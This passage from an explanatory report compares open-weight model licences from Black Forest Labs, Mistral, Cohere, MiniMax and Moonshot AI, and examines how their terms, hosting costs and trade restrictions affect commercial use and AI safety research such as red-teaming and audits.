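Users may pass on FLUX weights, changed or unchanged, for non-commercial purposes, provided they include the licence and an attribution notice and state any changes. Unsloth's *FLUX.2 [dev]*, for example, is an unmodified copy of a 32-billion-parameter FLUX model. Unsloth reposted it under the original terms so that people could download it without going through the access gate on the original page.

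The rule on outputs has changed back and forth. The original text of Black Forest Labs' *FLUX.1 [dev] Non-Commercial License* let people use images for any purpose, including commercial ones, but not to train a competing model. In June 2025, version 1.1 dropped the sentence about commercial use. In the Hugging Face thread *Licence v-1.1 removes “commercial outputs” line*, a user named Dodome asked the company whether the permission still stood, since the model page still advertised it. Other users replied with conflicting readings.

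Version 2.1 restores the permission for outputs but keeps a clause from the original that forbids commercial use of "any data produced by the FLUX Model". The specific permission probably prevails over the vaguer ban, but the two do not fit together well.

The licences also differ in how a user can lose the rights. Cohere's grant is irrevocable for anyone who complies, and a user who breaks the terms regains the rights automatically by fixing the problem within 30 days of discovering it. Mistral can end the Research License if the user breaks it, and the user must then delete every copy. Black Forest Labs can end its licence at any time by giving notice, even if the user has complied. Cohere's licence is therefore the most secure for a lab that plans a study of several years or hopes others will repeat it.

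### One engineer under each licence

Suppose an engineer at a for-profit safety firm fine-tunes a model to refuse dangerous requests, then publishes the new weights for free. With FLUX, an image model, the equivalent would be training it to stop producing, for example, fake nude pictures of real people.

Under the Mistral Research License, the engineer may not do this. The training is part of the engineer's daily work at a company, and the publication is distribution by a commercial entity, which Mistral forbids even when it is free. The licence is unclear only if the engineer does everything at home and posts the weights as a private person. Even then, Mistral could argue that the project is indirectly connected to the firm's business.

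Under the **Mistral Non-Production License**, the training looks permissible as research. Permission to publish depends on whether the firm is acting "in the course of a commercial activity". If the firm sells safety fine-tuning, a free sample of that service probably counts as commercial activity.

Cohere's licence allows both steps if the main aim is not commercial. The firm would have a good case if it published the weights so that others could check a research finding, but a poor one if it used them to advertise. If Command A wrote the examples of refusals, the same question arises about the training data under the use policy.

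The FLUX licence clearly allows the training, provided that no client pays for it. The engineer must also either run content filters or review the images for unlawful content before sharing them. The licence probably allows publication, since it covers non-commercial research by companies and the distribution of derivatives. But published weights may reach end users, and if a client hires the firm after seeing the model, that could count as indirect payment.

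The firm could ask a university to do the training and publish the weights under the university's name. That would remove most of the doubt under Cohere's and Black Forest Labs' licences. Under Mistral's Research License, the firm's involvement might make the project indirectly commercial, so the university would be taking a risk too.

Even if the engineer publishes the modified model lawfully, the original restrictions still apply to it. Other researchers could learn from the engineer's work, but a bank that wanted to use the safer version in its customer service would need a commercial licence from the developer.

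### Why developers reserve commercial rights

When Mistral AI (2024) introduced the Non-Production License, it said that partners were building high-margin products with its models, sometimes without contributing to Mistral's own "success, research, and independence". It said the new licence would let it support research while making companies that profited from its work pay.

The broader argument for non-commercial licences is that training a large model is expensive, and once the weights are released under a permissive licence, anybody can sell access to the model without paying the developer. A developer that expects this may keep the weights to itself and offer only an API. A non-commercial release protects the developer's sales and still gives many outsiders white-box access, which an API would not.

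Good evidence shows that research benefits from such releases. The work on truthful answers and automated attacks that followed LLaMA 1 needed access to a model's internals, which researchers got from non-commercial weights. Download figures are weaker evidence. Black Forest Labs' *FLUX.1 [dev]* page on Hugging Face showed about 620,000 downloads in a month, but the count does not distinguish safety labs from hobbyists making pictures.

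It is much harder to show that the developers would otherwise have released nothing. Black Forest Labs' choices are consistent with that claim. It kept FLUX.1 Kontext [pro] behind an API and released the [dev] version under non-commercial terms. It later also split the licensing of FLUX.2 klein, a family of small image models. According to rgb.ir, a reference site, the 4-billion-parameter version is under Apache 2.0 and scored 1030.1 on the Arena ranking of image models, while the 9-billion-parameter version is non-commercial and scored 1069.6. A company that gives away only what it cannot easily sell would make these choices, but it might also have released the larger model freely if it had no other choice.

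Mistral and Cohere both later released large models under Apache 2.0, which is some evidence against the claim that they could only afford to release weights under non-commercial terms. Their circumstances may have changed by then, possibly because free Chinese models had made the older terms less valuable, though this is a guess.

### Who the restrictions keep out

The main objection is that these licences shut out safety work by companies. The terms of Mistral's Research License do exclude it. A company can ask for a separate licence, but Mistral decides at its sole discretion whether to grant one. Cohere refers people who want an exception to its sales department. Black Forest Labs is easier to deal with because its *EU Self-Hosted Commercial License Terms* set out standard conditions for paid use on a company's own machines and refer to a public price list.

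The need for permission is a particular problem for testers, because the developer can refuse anyone who plans to publish its model's failures. As with Meta's user threshold, there seems to be no public record of a refusal or an abandoned project, which is weak evidence either way.

The second objection is that unclear terms deter careful people from work that the developer would have allowed. The FLUX and Cohere discussions document this confusion, as does *Can I use the model's output code to develop software*, in which nib12345, a web developer at a company, asked about using code generated by a Mistral model on a commercial website. Another user quoted the Non-Production License and summed it up as "Stay away from these models". That was probably sound advice for the web developer, since writing code for a live site is neither testing nor research. But a red-teamer who followed it would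 give up rights that Mistral had granted.

All three discussions began with questions about commercial use, and none of the people asking described a safety project. The discussions are therefore only indirect evidence that safety research has suffered, though they are good evidence that ordinary readers cannot tell what the licences permit.

Developers can reserve commercial rights without keeping company researchers out. Black Forest Labs reserves those rights and still lets for-profit companies test its models. Mistral's complaint in 2024 was about products, and its first licence restricted products but did not restrict testing. An internal red team that sells nothing built on Mistral Large takes no revenue from Mistral, so the Research License excludes more people than Mistral's argument justifies.

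### Where the three developers stood in late 2026

Mistral's licences have come to allow much more commercial use, though not steadily. It released the Mistral 3 family, including Mistral Large 3, under Apache 2.0 in December 2025. In 2026 it used different terms for a 128-billion-parameter model, which Mistral AI's *Mistral Medium 3.5 128B* describes as a modified MIT licence for commercial and non-commercial use, with exceptions for companies with large revenue.

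Mistral's modified MIT licence gives no rights to users whose company or employer had worldwide revenue above $20 million in the preceding month. A small safety firm can therefore do everything in the engineer's example and sell the result, while a researcher at Google can do none of it, even for a free paper. Read literally, "employer" also covers any university with an income of more than about $240 million a year, which includes many of the universities that do AI research. The model card mentions only companies, so Mistral probably did not intend this.

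Mistral Large 4, which has about a trillion parameters, went on sale through Mistral's API on October 6, 2026. Mistral AI's *Mistral Large 4 (Le Chonk) is now open weight* announced the release of the weights later that month. Stanciuc (2026), in *Mistral releases open weights for its 1 trillion-parameter Large 4 model*, reports that three weeks of extra training before the release raised the model's coding and cyber defence scores. According to a Japanese news report, 日本時事新聞's *仏ミストラル、最大AI「Mistral Large 4」の重みを公開 1兆パラメーター、商用利用も可* (2026), companies may modify the model and use it commercially on their own servers, and only businesses that offer it to others through an API need a separate contract. Mistral used to exclude company researchers and now charges hosting providers instead.

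Tech Jack Solutions' *Cohere Releases Command A+ Under Apache 2.0* reports that Command A+, Cohere's new 218-billion-parameter model, has none of the company's earlier non-commercial terms. A safety firm can test, change, publish and sell it.

Black Forest Labs has changed its licensing least of the three. It released FLUX.1 [schnell] under Apache 2.0 in 2024 and later used the same licence for the smaller klein model, but FLUX.2 [dev] and the larger klein model remain non-commercial. The European Open Source AI Index (2026), which grades AI releases on openness, lists FLUX.2 [dev] under a licence that the Open Source Initiative has not approved.

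None of the three companies has stopped releasing weights altogether, but a new licence for a new model does not automatically lift the restrictions on older ones. The original Codestral weights, for example, are still under the Non-Production License. In 2024 a company could avoid that licence by paying for Mistral's API, but according to Mistral AI's *Codestral* page, the company retired the original version from its service in June 2025. Anyone who wants to repeat an experiment on it now needs the weights.

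## MiniMax M2.7, a large model closed to commercial use

While Mistral and Cohere were loosening their licence terms, the Chinese company MiniMax tightened its own for one model. In April 2026 it released the weights of M2.7, a language model with about 230 billion parameters, under a licence that forbids all commercial use without written permission. Two months earlier, a safety firm could have sold an audit of the previous model, M2.5, without asking MiniMax for permission.

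### The terms before M2.7

MiniMax had already used several licences. According to the reference site systems-analysis.ru, the company released its M1 model under Apache 2.0 and an earlier model, Text-01, under its own licence. The Text-01 licence banned using the model or its outputs "to improve any other large language model", the same words Meta had used for Llama 2.

M2 first appeared on Hugging Face with an MIT label. MiniMax later replaced the label with "modified-mit" and added a link to the licence text on GitHub (rogeryoungh, *Update LICENSE*). In *YES!!*, CyborgPaloma had thanked the company for choosing MIT, then returned to complain that it had switched "without saying anything". The edit changed only the labelling, so it doesn't show whether MiniMax changed the terms or corrected a mistake. Anyone who had relied on the MIT label had either been misinformed or lost rights for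 future downloads.

MiniMax (2026) wrote a longer licence for M2.5, dated February 13, 2026. It let anyone use, modify and distribute the model and did not bar commercial use. It also listed nine prohibited uses, including any military purpose.

### A change shortly before release

Accounts of what happened next differ, mainly on when MiniMax changed the licence. An early version of M2.7's GitHub repository contains a file named LICENSE-CODE, in which MiniMax (2025) allows commercial use as long as the product displays "MiniMax M2.7" in its user interface.

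In MiniMax's discussion forum on Hugging Face, a developer linked to an earlier version of the repository and said that the licence had been "much more reasonable" six hours before the public release. Another developer identified the earlier licence file as LICENSE-MODEL and thought it had never taken effect. A third, in the NVIDIA developer forum thread *MiniMax M2.5 released (not available on HuggingFace as of now)*, described the change as coming "seemingly mere moments before release".

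These accounts differ on the number of hours but agree that MiniMax prepared looser terms, replaced them, and then published the weights. NVIDIA's *MiniMax M2.7* (2026) dates the release to April 11. People who downloaded M2.7 that day therefore received it under the non-commercial licence, and MiniMax did not take away rights they already had. Somebody might try to rely on the older text, which is still visible in the history, but its filename on GitHub refers to the code, and MiniMax doesn't seem to have offered the weights to the public under it.

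MiniMax changed the licence again after the release, this time in users' favour. The text that developers first discussed had four numbered clauses. Old Zhang's AI Learning reports in *Is the Era of Commercial‑Ready Chinese Open‑Source LLMs Ending?* that MiniMax later added a fifth, which lists permitted free uses. The earlier text did not mention universities or research.

### "Modified MIT"

MiniMax labelled the new licence "modified MIT", and the name annoyed developers more than the restriction did because it could suggest that M2.7 was free for business use. In another thread on MiniMax's forum, one developer called the model "proprietary code with viewable weights". Others replied that the company had given away an expensive model for research and owed nobody anything more.

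Ryan Lee, who leads MiniMax's work with developers, replied in the first thread. Lee agreed that the label had been "a poor choice of framing" and had already changed it. Lee wrote that some colleagues had opposed releasing the weights at all, and that the licence was the best result available. This is unusually direct support for the claim that developers sometimes release weights only under a non-commercial licence, though it comes from an employee defending the licence.

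Lee attributed the restriction to companies that hosted MiniMax's models badly. Some compressed the models too heavily or substituted another model without telling users, who then blamed MiniMax for the poor results. *Old Zhang's AI Learning* gives a more commercial explanation, in which Chinese cloud companies were selling cheap coding subscriptions built on open models and taking customers from the models' developers. Both explanations concern hosting. Several developers suggested that MiniMax instead use its trademark to stop bad hosts from trading on its name, which would not have restricted anyone else.

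Lee also said that personal use came with "no strings attached" and that companies would not necessarily have to pay, but should write to MiniMax first. Developers objected that a court would go by the licence, not a forum post. Their concern was justified, because the licence's list of prohibited uses applies to personal projects too. NVIDIA's page still misleadingly gives the discarded name, "Modified MIT License", as additional information about the model.

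### What the licence allows

The current licence (MiniMax, 2026) lets anyone use, copy, modify, publish, distribute and sublicense the model for non-commercial purposes if they keep the copyright and permission notices (clause 1). Commercial users, from one-person businesses to large companies, need prior written authorisation (clause 3) and must display "Built with MiniMax M2.7" (clause 2).

The fourth clause defines commercial use as any use "primarily intended for commercial advantage or monetary compensation". It then gives three examples:

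- offering a product or service for a fee that uses or relies on the model
- using an API for the model commercially, including to support a business's operations
- deploying or supplying a fine-tuned or otherwise modified version for any commercial purpose

The word "primarily" allows for a mixed motive, much as Cohere's licence does, but the examples are stricter. A firm might do an audit mainly because it cares about the result and still be offering a service for a fee.

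The fifth clause allows free personal use, including research and experiments on one's own machine, and free non-commercial research or education by non-profit organisations, academic institutions and "researchers". It permits modification "solely" for these purposes. MiniMax does not define "researchers" or require an affiliation, so an independent researcher qualifies easily. A scientist at a safety firm who studies M2.7 for a freely available paper also has a reasonable case for qualifying, and a better one than under Mistral's Research License.

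The fifth clause does not mention government institutes such as AISI, but they can probably rely on the word "researchers" or on the opening permission, which covers any person with a non-commercial purpose. MiniMax kept that wider permission when it added the clause, so the clause seems to list only some of the permitted cases.

A university lab may red-team M2.7, examine its activations, train it to refuse dangerous requests and publish the modified weights. A company that wants to use the safer version in a product needs authorisation, because the restriction on commercial use covers derivative models.

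The licence has no clause covering the model's outputs. If a developer used M2.7 in their spare time to fix a bug in Linux, companies that later ran Linux would probably not be breaking MiniMax's terms, though some developers feared they would. Fixing the bug would not be primarily commercial, and a company that runs the finished code is not using the model. For the same reason, a lab could probably publish M2.7's answers to a set of dangerous prompts and let others use them to train a filter. This reasoning would not cover generating those answers for a paying client.

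An appendix bans five kinds of use, down from nine for M2.5. The ban on military purposes remains, and covers anyone who would "assist with, engage in or otherwise support" one. Even a non-commercial university project could fall under the ban if a defence ministry funded it. So could a government test of whether the model would help an army plan an attack, even if the test is meant to prevent that.

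### A paid audit for a hospital

Suppose a hospital that charges its patients runs a chatbot built on M2.7 to answer questions about their medicines. The hospital pays a safety firm to find out whether users can get the chatbot to give dangerous advice.

| Activity | Commercial use? | Authorisation needed? |
|---|---|---|
| The hospital runs the chatbot for paying patients | Yes | Yes |
| The firm sends test prompts to the hospital's system | Probably | The hospital's may be enough, if it covers contractors |
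| The firm downloads M2.7 and examines its internals for the hospital | Yes | Yes, unless the hospital's authorisation extends to the firm |
| The firm fine-tunes the model and supplies a safer version | Yes | Yes, for the firm to supply it and the hospital to run it |
| A university runs the tests unpaid and publishes the results | No | No |

The hospital's position would not change much if it were a non-profit, because the fifth clause covers non-profits only for research and education, and treating patients is neither. A public hospital that charges nobody has a better argument, because it may be seeking neither profit nor payment.

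The second row is the least certain. MiniMax grants its licence to people who obtain a copy of the model, and a firm that only types questions into the hospital's chatbot doesn't obtain one. But the definition of commercial use mentions APIs, and the firm is using one for paid work. The simplest solution is for the hospital, when it applies for its own authorisation, to ask MiniMax for terms that cover outside testers. If it doesn't, the firm should ask separately before it downloads anything.

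The firm could also send its prompts to M2.7 through a hosting provider that has a deal with MiniMax. *Old Zhang's AI Learning* reports that Ollama obtained a commercial licence before offering the model as a cloud service. One developer on the forum thought a licensed host's customers would have to follow the host's terms instead of MiniMax's. If so, the firm could do ordinary red-teaming this way, but it would have only black-box access and would be testing the model without the hospital's instructions and filters.

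The lack of payment helps the university, but whether its test counts as non-commercial also depends on how it uses the findings. The test is clearly non-commercial research if the university publishes them. If it gives the hospital a private report so that the chatbot can launch sooner, MiniMax could argue that the work was intended for commercial advantage, since the definition does not specify whose advantage counts. Charging the hospital only for staff time could raise the same problem, because that is still payment.

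There seems to be no public report of anyone asking MiniMax for authorisation to do safety work on M2.7. The only publicly reported authorisation is Ollama's hosting licence. Lee invited developers to describe legitimate uses that the clauses blocked and promised to take them to the team, but those who replied wrote about coding, hosting and the meaning of "open source". A safety firm might have received permission quickly, but it would have had no published price, deadline or criteria to plan around.

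### MiniMax's later models

MiniMax relaxed its terms with M3, a larger model that also handles images and video. Its Community License allows commercial use with attribution and notice to the company, and requires prior authorisation only above $20 million in annual revenue. In summaries of the licence, systems-analysis.ru applies that threshold to the product's revenue, while PulseAugur's *MiniMax AI releases open-weight multimodal M3 model* applies it to the company's. A small safety firm could do the hospital audit under either reading, provided it notified MiniMax. If the threshold applies to company revenue, the hospital might need authorisation, because few hospitals take in less than $20 million.

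On MiniMax's M3 forum, developers thanked Lee for the change, although one complained that the definition of commercial use was still ambiguous. Another asked Lee to apply the M3 licence to M2.7. MiniMax does not appear to have done so, so a researcher who needs M2.7 is still bound by the older terms.

MiniMax restricts its video model H3 differently, by requiring people in the European Union, the United Kingdom, South Korea and the United States to get a separate licence to use the weights. In its answers to licence questions, MiniMax cites unsettled regulation and, for the United States, a copyright case brought by Hollywood studios. It promises licences to applicants who commit to "robust compliance controls and guardrails". That condition suits a company building a video service, but a researcher who wants to remove the safeguards to see what the model can produce could hardly agree to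 it honestly.

One user asked whether people in these places needed a formal licence just to post research outputs. Lee's reply addressed only the user's other question, about the website that hosted the application form. Lee later wrote that applicants would get access automatically, which is hard to reconcile with the company's promise to review each deployment. The form also required a company name, and an independent researcher may not have one. MiniMax did promise to announce future licence changes "instead of making silent updates".

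The company released the weights of M3.1 Flash on October 23, according to TechNode's *MiniMax releases open weights for 428-billion-parameter M3.1 Flash model* (2026). On the same day, it told the Hong Kong stock exchange that it had completed the technology export registration China requires for open-sourcing certain models and licensing them abroad. 每日经济新闻's *MINIMAX：已完成模型开源及海外授权使用所需商务部技术出口登记手续* (2026) reports that the registration covered some recent models and some that MiniMax expected to release. Researchers outside China therefore depend on both the licence and MiniMax completing this registration.

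MiniMax launched M4 through its own services on December 3, 2026. The model has 2.74 trillion parameters, and the company describes it as its most intelligent yet. A day later, the model's repository held only a technical report and a notice that the weights would follow, according to *MiniMax M4 출시* (2026), a post on a Korean PyTorch forum. TrustList's *MiniMax M4* reports that MiniMax wants its own staff and outside evaluators to check the model's safety before it publishes the weights, and hopes this will take only weeks. MiniMax has not published a licence. It has also reduced some of the public version's cybersecurity abilities, and will give a separate Cyber edition only to security research institutions it approves.

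## Kimi K3 and the clause on hosting for others

MiniMax complained about hosting, but its licence for M2.7 restricted every commercial user. Moonshot AI released the weights of Kimi K3 on July 27, 2026, under a licence whose main restriction applies to companies that sell access to models. Universities, safety firms and most other businesses can use, change and sell K3 without asking Moonshot's permission. The restriction still affects many of them, because K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters and few research groups own computers that can run it, so they depend on the companies that host it.

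### When a company needs an agreement

The licence from Moonshot AI first gives everyone permission to use, modify, fine-tune, distribute and sell the model. A company needs a separate agreement with Moonshot only if it meets all three of these conditions:

1. The company or an affiliate runs a "Model as a Service" business. This means giving third parties access to a language model, or to fine-tuning, with meaningful control over the inputs, parameters or training data. Selling access through an API is the usual case.
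2. The company and its affiliates together have revenue above $20 million over any 12 consecutive months.
3. The company wants to use K3 or a derivative model for a commercial purpose.

The first condition excludes products that use the model only inside a specific feature, and services that only pass requests to another host. But it does not explicitly require the company's service to offer K3, so, read literally, it also covers a developer that sells API access only to its own models, such as OpenAI or Anthropic.

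The second condition counts all revenue, not just revenue from K3, which some reports get wrong. For Amazon, shoe sales would count as well as cloud revenue. As one user pointed out in a discussion on Moonshot AI's Hugging Face page, the threshold is also based on revenue, not profit, so a host can exceed it while losing money.

Moonshot does not define "commercial purpose", but the third condition still makes its clause milder than Meta's 700-million-user threshold, which also applied to non-commercial use.

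The licence also exempts internal use, and use of K3 through Moonshot's own products or its "certified inference partners", the hosts it has approved.

| User | Sells access to models? | Revenue above $20 million? | Commercial purpose? | Agreement needed? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| University lab writing a paper on K3 | No | Often | No | No |
| Safety firm auditing K3 for a client | No | Perhaps | Yes | No |
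| Small host selling K3 through an API | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| Large cloud company selling K3 through an API | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Large AI developer using K3 as an internal coding tool | Yes | Yes | Yes | No, because the use is internal |

A safety firm can therefore use K3 for paid work that would need permission under MiniMax M2.7's non-commercial clause. Whatever its revenue, the firm could train K3 to refuse dangerous requests and sell the new weights to a bank, because the bank would run the model itself. If the firm instead hosted the model and sold the bank API access, it would need an agreement once its revenue passed $20 million.

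The licence has no output clause. A lab that downloads K3 may use it to judge another model's answers or write its training data.

### The change from Kimi K2

Moonshot's terms for Kimi K2, released in July 2025, were much looser. *Moonshot AI Modified MIT 2025*, an entry in the ScanCode LicenseDB catalogue of software licences, gives the full text and classes the licence as permissive. It is the MIT licence with one addition, a requirement that commercial products with more than 100 million monthly users, or more than $20 million in monthly revenue, prominently display the name "Kimi K2". A cloud company of any size could sell access to K2 without contacting Moonshot.

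K3's licence keeps this display rule with the new name, so it contains two $20 million figures. The one in the display rule applies to one product's revenue in a month, and the one in the hosting rule applies to the whole corporate group's revenue over a year.

Willison (2026), in *moonshotai/Kimi-K3*, notes that Moonshot has dropped the name "modified MIT" and credits the company for consistently calling K3 "open weight" instead of open source. Some users objected even to "open weight". One wrote on Hugging Face that K3 was "a licensable model essentially", and another replied that a company that had spent so much on a model would naturally protect it from very large corporations.

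### What it costs to run K3

K3's weights take up 1.56 terabytes. The easiest way to run K3 is on eight NVIDIA B300 or eight AMD MI355X chips, according to *Kimi K3 Is Here* (2026), a guide from the makers of vLLM, a popular program for running models. Eight of NVIDIA's earlier B200 chips do not have enough memory to hold the weights, as the hosting company umans.ai explains in *Kimi K3 from day zero*.

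Several companies have published prices for hardware that can run K3. Runpod rents eight B300s for $71.92 an hour, and DigitalOcean puts eight AMD MI350X chips at about $38 an hour. Hyperstack ran K3 on 32 older H100 chips at $64 an hour. Featherless calculates that K3 needs two servers with eight H200 chips each, and gives a median rental price of $4.29 per chip per hour.

| Rented hardware | Cost per hour | Cost of a full week |
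|---|---|---|
| 8 AMD MI350X (DigitalOcean) | About $38 | About $6,400 |
| 32 NVIDIA H100 (Hyperstack) | $64 | About $10,800 |
| 16 NVIDIA H200 (Featherless) | About $69 | About $11,500 |
| 8 NVIDIA B300 (Runpod) | About $72 | About $12,100 |

A funded university lab could afford a week of interpretability work at these prices, but most independent researchers could not. Buying the two H200 servers would cost about $740,000 before electricity, cooling and staff, according to Featherless. Runpod advises rental customers to allow about an hour for downloading and loading the weights, which adds about $72 to the cost of a first session.

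These figures are for a single small team. Moonshot recommends a cluster of at least 64 chips, according to Fireworks AI's *Kimi K3 on Fireworks*, but that advice is for serving many users at once.

Retraining all of K3's weights would be far more expensive. By a common rule of thumb, full fine-tuning needs about 16 bytes of memory per parameter, or about 45 terabytes for K3. That would take about 156 B300 chips, or 20 of Runpod's servers, and cost around $1,400 an hour. Clever engineering could reduce the cost, but probably not to what an ordinary academic grant would cover.

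Compression makes K3 cheaper to run. Runpod mentions a version from Unsloth that takes up 594 gigabytes, a little over a third of the original size. Featherless warns that versions small enough to run on hardware a well-funded team might already own no longer match K3's published benchmark results. This is a particular problem for safety research, since a jailbreak that works on a heavily compressed copy may not work on the original.

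### Using K3 through a host

Most researchers will therefore use K3 through a hosting provider, which is cheap for red-teaming. Fireworks AI's *Kimi K3* page lists $3 per million input tokens and $15 per million output tokens (a token is a short piece of text). At those prices, sending 10,000 attack prompts of 500 tokens each and getting answers of 2,000 tokens each costs $315.

Some hosts also offer fine-tuning. The cheapest method is LoRA, which leaves the original weights unchanged and trains a small set of extra numbers, called an adapter, that changes how the model behaves. Fireworks AI says in *Make Kimi K3 Yours* that a small reinforcement-learning run costs about $65 and takes 30 to 60 minutes. Reinforcement learning scores the model's attempts at a task and adjusts the model towards those that score well. In one demonstration, Fireworks trained K3 to reach a target number by arithmetic.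 Within about ten training steps, K3 went from getting about 80% of the way there to a nearly perfect score.

Fireworks did not test safety training, but it recommends LoRA for changing a model's behaviour and style, and refusing requests is a behaviour. A researcher could plausibly use the service to strengthen K3's refusals, or to remove them and measure what the model can then do. But Fireworks offers K3 training only in a private preview, so researchers have to request access.

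Together AI (2026) offers both LoRA and full-weight training on Kimi models through a partnership with Moonshot. The company says its customers can remove the attribution the licence requires. A host with its own agreement can evidently offer customers better terms than the public licence does.

Thinking Machines' *Tinker*, another training service, added the earlier Kimi K2 Thinking to its list of models. Its users face a different problem. According to *Model Deprecations*, the company may retire a model that few people use or that a newer version has replaced. The company aims to give notice, but a lab that wanted to repeat an experiment a year later might have to use another service or rent the hardware.

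Interpretability researchers need access to K3's activations, which neither Fireworks nor Together AI advertises. The practical way to get it is to rent a whole machine and load the weights onto it. Runpod customers who rent a dedicated machine can fine-tune the model and control the software that runs it, while customers of its shared K3 service can only send prompts. On a dedicated machine, the researcher runs K3 and Runpod only rents out the computer, so the hosting clause should not apply.

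The clause could also keep other people from using what researchers produce. If a university trained a safer version of K3 and published the weights, few people could run it themselves, and a large host would need Moonshot's agreement to offer it, because the clause covers derivative models.

The hosting company umans.ai had K3 running on the day the weights came out, and reports that it has no deal with Moonshot and pays it no share of revenue. The licence allows this if the company and its affiliates are below $20 million. One Hugging Face user had argued that no company that small could afford the hardware, which the user estimated at about $1 million. Umans.ai looks like a counterexample, although the argument probably holds for most small companies.

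### Terms that hosts add

A researcher who uses a host must follow the host's terms, which can be stricter than Moonshot's. Databricks, a data and AI company, bars customers from using Kimi models or their outputs to "build, train, distill, develop, or improve" any product or model that competes with Kimi. It may suspend a customer immediately if it reasonably suspects a violation.

This brings back the problem with Llama 2's output clause, although K3's own licence has no such clause. Suppose a university uses K3 to write examples of good refusals, then trains an open general-purpose chatbot on them. The licence allows this if the university runs K3 on a rented machine, but getting the same examples through Databricks could break Databricks' terms, because the chatbot might compete with Kimi. Those terms make no exception for research or for models given away for free.

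Databricks may have written this rule on its own initiative, but the rule protects Moonshot's business, so Moonshot may well have asked for it.

Hosts also differ in how they handle data. Microsoft began offering K3 through Fireworks on July 30, according to TechNode's *Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 reaches enterprise users through Fireworks on Microsoft Foundry* (2026). Microsoft warns in its *FW-Kimi-K3* listing that customer data will leave its systems and that different compliance rules will apply. Fireworks says it does not keep prompts or answers by default. A team whose test questions include dangerous biology would need to check both companies' terms, and perhaps get its own institution's approval, before sending anything.

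### A rival's safety team publishes transcripts

The licence is hardest to interpret for researchers at other AI companies. Suppose a large developer sells its own models through an API, and its safety team downloads K3, tries to get dangerous advice from it, and publishes a free paper with 500 transcripts of K3's answers.

The developer meets the first two conditions because it sells access to models and has far more than $20 million in revenue. It needs an agreement only if the paper has a commercial purpose and the work does not count as internal use. Moonshot defines internal use as any use that does not make K3, "its outputs, or its underlying capabilities available to third parties".

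On a strict reading, the team needs an agreement with its competitor before it can publish transcripts of the competitor's model failing. Safety research is part of the company's business, and the company may use the findings to improve its products or to persuade customers that the competitor's model is unsafe. The transcripts are outputs, and publishing them makes them available to third parties, so the exemption for internal use does not apply.

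On a looser reading, a free safety paper has no commercial purpose, so the third condition is not met and the team needs no exemption. The team could also argue that the experiments were internal even though the paper was public, and that Moonshot meant to stop companies from supplying K3's answers as a service. This second argument is weaker because the definition mentions outputs without any such qualification.

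The looser reading seems better. If everything a company did counted as commercial, Moonshot would have had little reason to include the third condition. But the licence does not define the term, so a cautious lawyer might tell the team to write to the address Moonshot gives for questions.

The team could avoid the question by publishing only scores and descriptions, which are probably not outputs, but other researchers would then find it harder to check the results. The team could also generate the transcripts through one of Moonshot's certified partners. The exemption for partners has no condition about third parties, so the hosting clause would not stop the team from publishing. However, the team would probably have to do without activations. The partner might also have a rule like Databricks', which would cause a problem if the company later used the transcripts to improve its own model.

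A university lab that published the same transcripts would have none of these problems, because it does not sell access to models.

### Why Moonshot wants agreements with hosts

Like Mistral in 2024, Moonshot wants a share of what other companies earn from its models. Interconnected, a blog on technology and policy, points out that Chinese developers who release their weights have earned money only through their own APIs, while other companies hosting the models collect some of the revenue. Moonshot is also preparing to sell shares to the public, which gives it another reason to seek income.

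Interconnected reports that Moonshot kept the weights of its first Kimi model private, but the model attracted so little interest that the company released the weights of later ones. Moonshot also lacks the computing power to serve everyone itself, and had to pause new sign-ups after K3's launch. It needs other companies to host the model, and the licence lets it charge the large ones.

In August, Moonshot was seeking up to 30% of the revenue from K3 services on Microsoft's, Amazon's and Google's clouds, according to *Moonshot AI in talks with Microsoft, Google, Amazon over Kimi K3 revenue*, a Reuters report in The Jerusalem Post. It had already signed similar agreements with some smaller cloud companies. Unresolved issues in the talks included data access and how to audit customers' token use. Red-teamers would want to know how these issues are settled, since they may not want the developer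 to see their prompts.

Amazon added K3 to Bedrock, its service for using AI models, in September. *Kimi与海外云厂商分成模式正式落地* (吕, 2026) reports that this put the revenue-sharing arrangement into effect, and that Moonshot has a similar one with Alibaba's cloud. TMTPost's *亚马逊官宣接入Kimi K3，Kimi与海外云厂商分成模式正式落地* says the Amazon deal is the first time a Chinese developer has supplied a model to one of the three largest global cloud companies in return for a share of revenue.

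These agreements may raise the prices researchers pay. When the weights came out, seven hosts offered K3 on the marketplace OpenRouter, and Willison found that most charged the same as Moonshot. One Hugging Face user blamed the licence for the lack of competition. That is plausible, since a host that owes Moonshot a share of its revenue has less room to cut prices. But K3 is also expensive for anyone to run.

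### Contracts and US trade restrictions

The agreements may also make it easier for the US government to cut off access to K3, as Interconnected argued on the day the weights came out. Before K3, an American host could download a Kimi model and sell access to it without dealing with Moonshot. Peter Harrell, a former Biden administration official, has argued that it is unclear whether courts would let the government prohibit this, because a download might count as an exempt transfer of information.

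A host that signs a contract with Moonshot is clearly doing business with it. Under the ICTS rule, the Commerce Department can block technology transactions with companies from countries it classes as foreign adversaries. The government could also put Moonshot on a sanctions list, which would make it illegal for Americans to do business with the company. Either measure would apply much more clearly to a revenue-sharing contract than to a download.

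A week before K3's weights came out, Axios' *The secret Trump administration battle to fight Chinese AI* (2026) reported that the Commerce Department had considered adding several Chinese AI developers to its Entity List the previous year, and that K3 had revived efforts to restrict Chinese models. Axios said a listing would effectively cut off American access without a government licence.

Michael Kratsios, a technology official in the Trump administration, then accused Moonshot of distilling Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 on a large scale (Chow, 2026, *Trump tech official accuses China's Moonshot AI of stealing from Anthropic*). Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said he might put Moonshot on a trade blacklist. Moonshot denied that distillation explained K3's performance, which it attributed to changes in the model's architecture.

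There seems to be no public record of the government listing Moonshot or blocking one of its hosting contracts by early December 2026. Amazon went ahead with its agreement despite the threats. In November the government announced a rule to restrict Chinese companies' remote access to advanced chips, and Moonshot dropped a $150 million deal to use NVIDIA chips in Indonesia, according to The Information's *China’s Moonshot AI Scraps $150 Million Deal to Access Nvidia Chips*. That rule affects how Moonshot trains and runs its models, but it doesn't determine whether an American company may host them.

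Interconnected's legal argument is therefore untested, but it seems sound within its limited scope. If the government blocked the contracts, large American hosts would probably have to stop offering K3, and researchers would lose the $65 training runs and the cheap prompting. Researchers might still be allowed to use weights they had already downloaded, on machines that cost $38 to $72 an hour.

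## Conduct rules that reach red-teaming, and proposed protections for researchers

Kimi K3's main restriction depends on what a company sells, but conduct clauses apply to everyone, so a university lab can break one even if its work is non-commercial by every definition. Red-teamers are especially likely to do so. They test whether a model will write a phishing email by asking it for one, and if the model complies, they have produced content that the licence bans.

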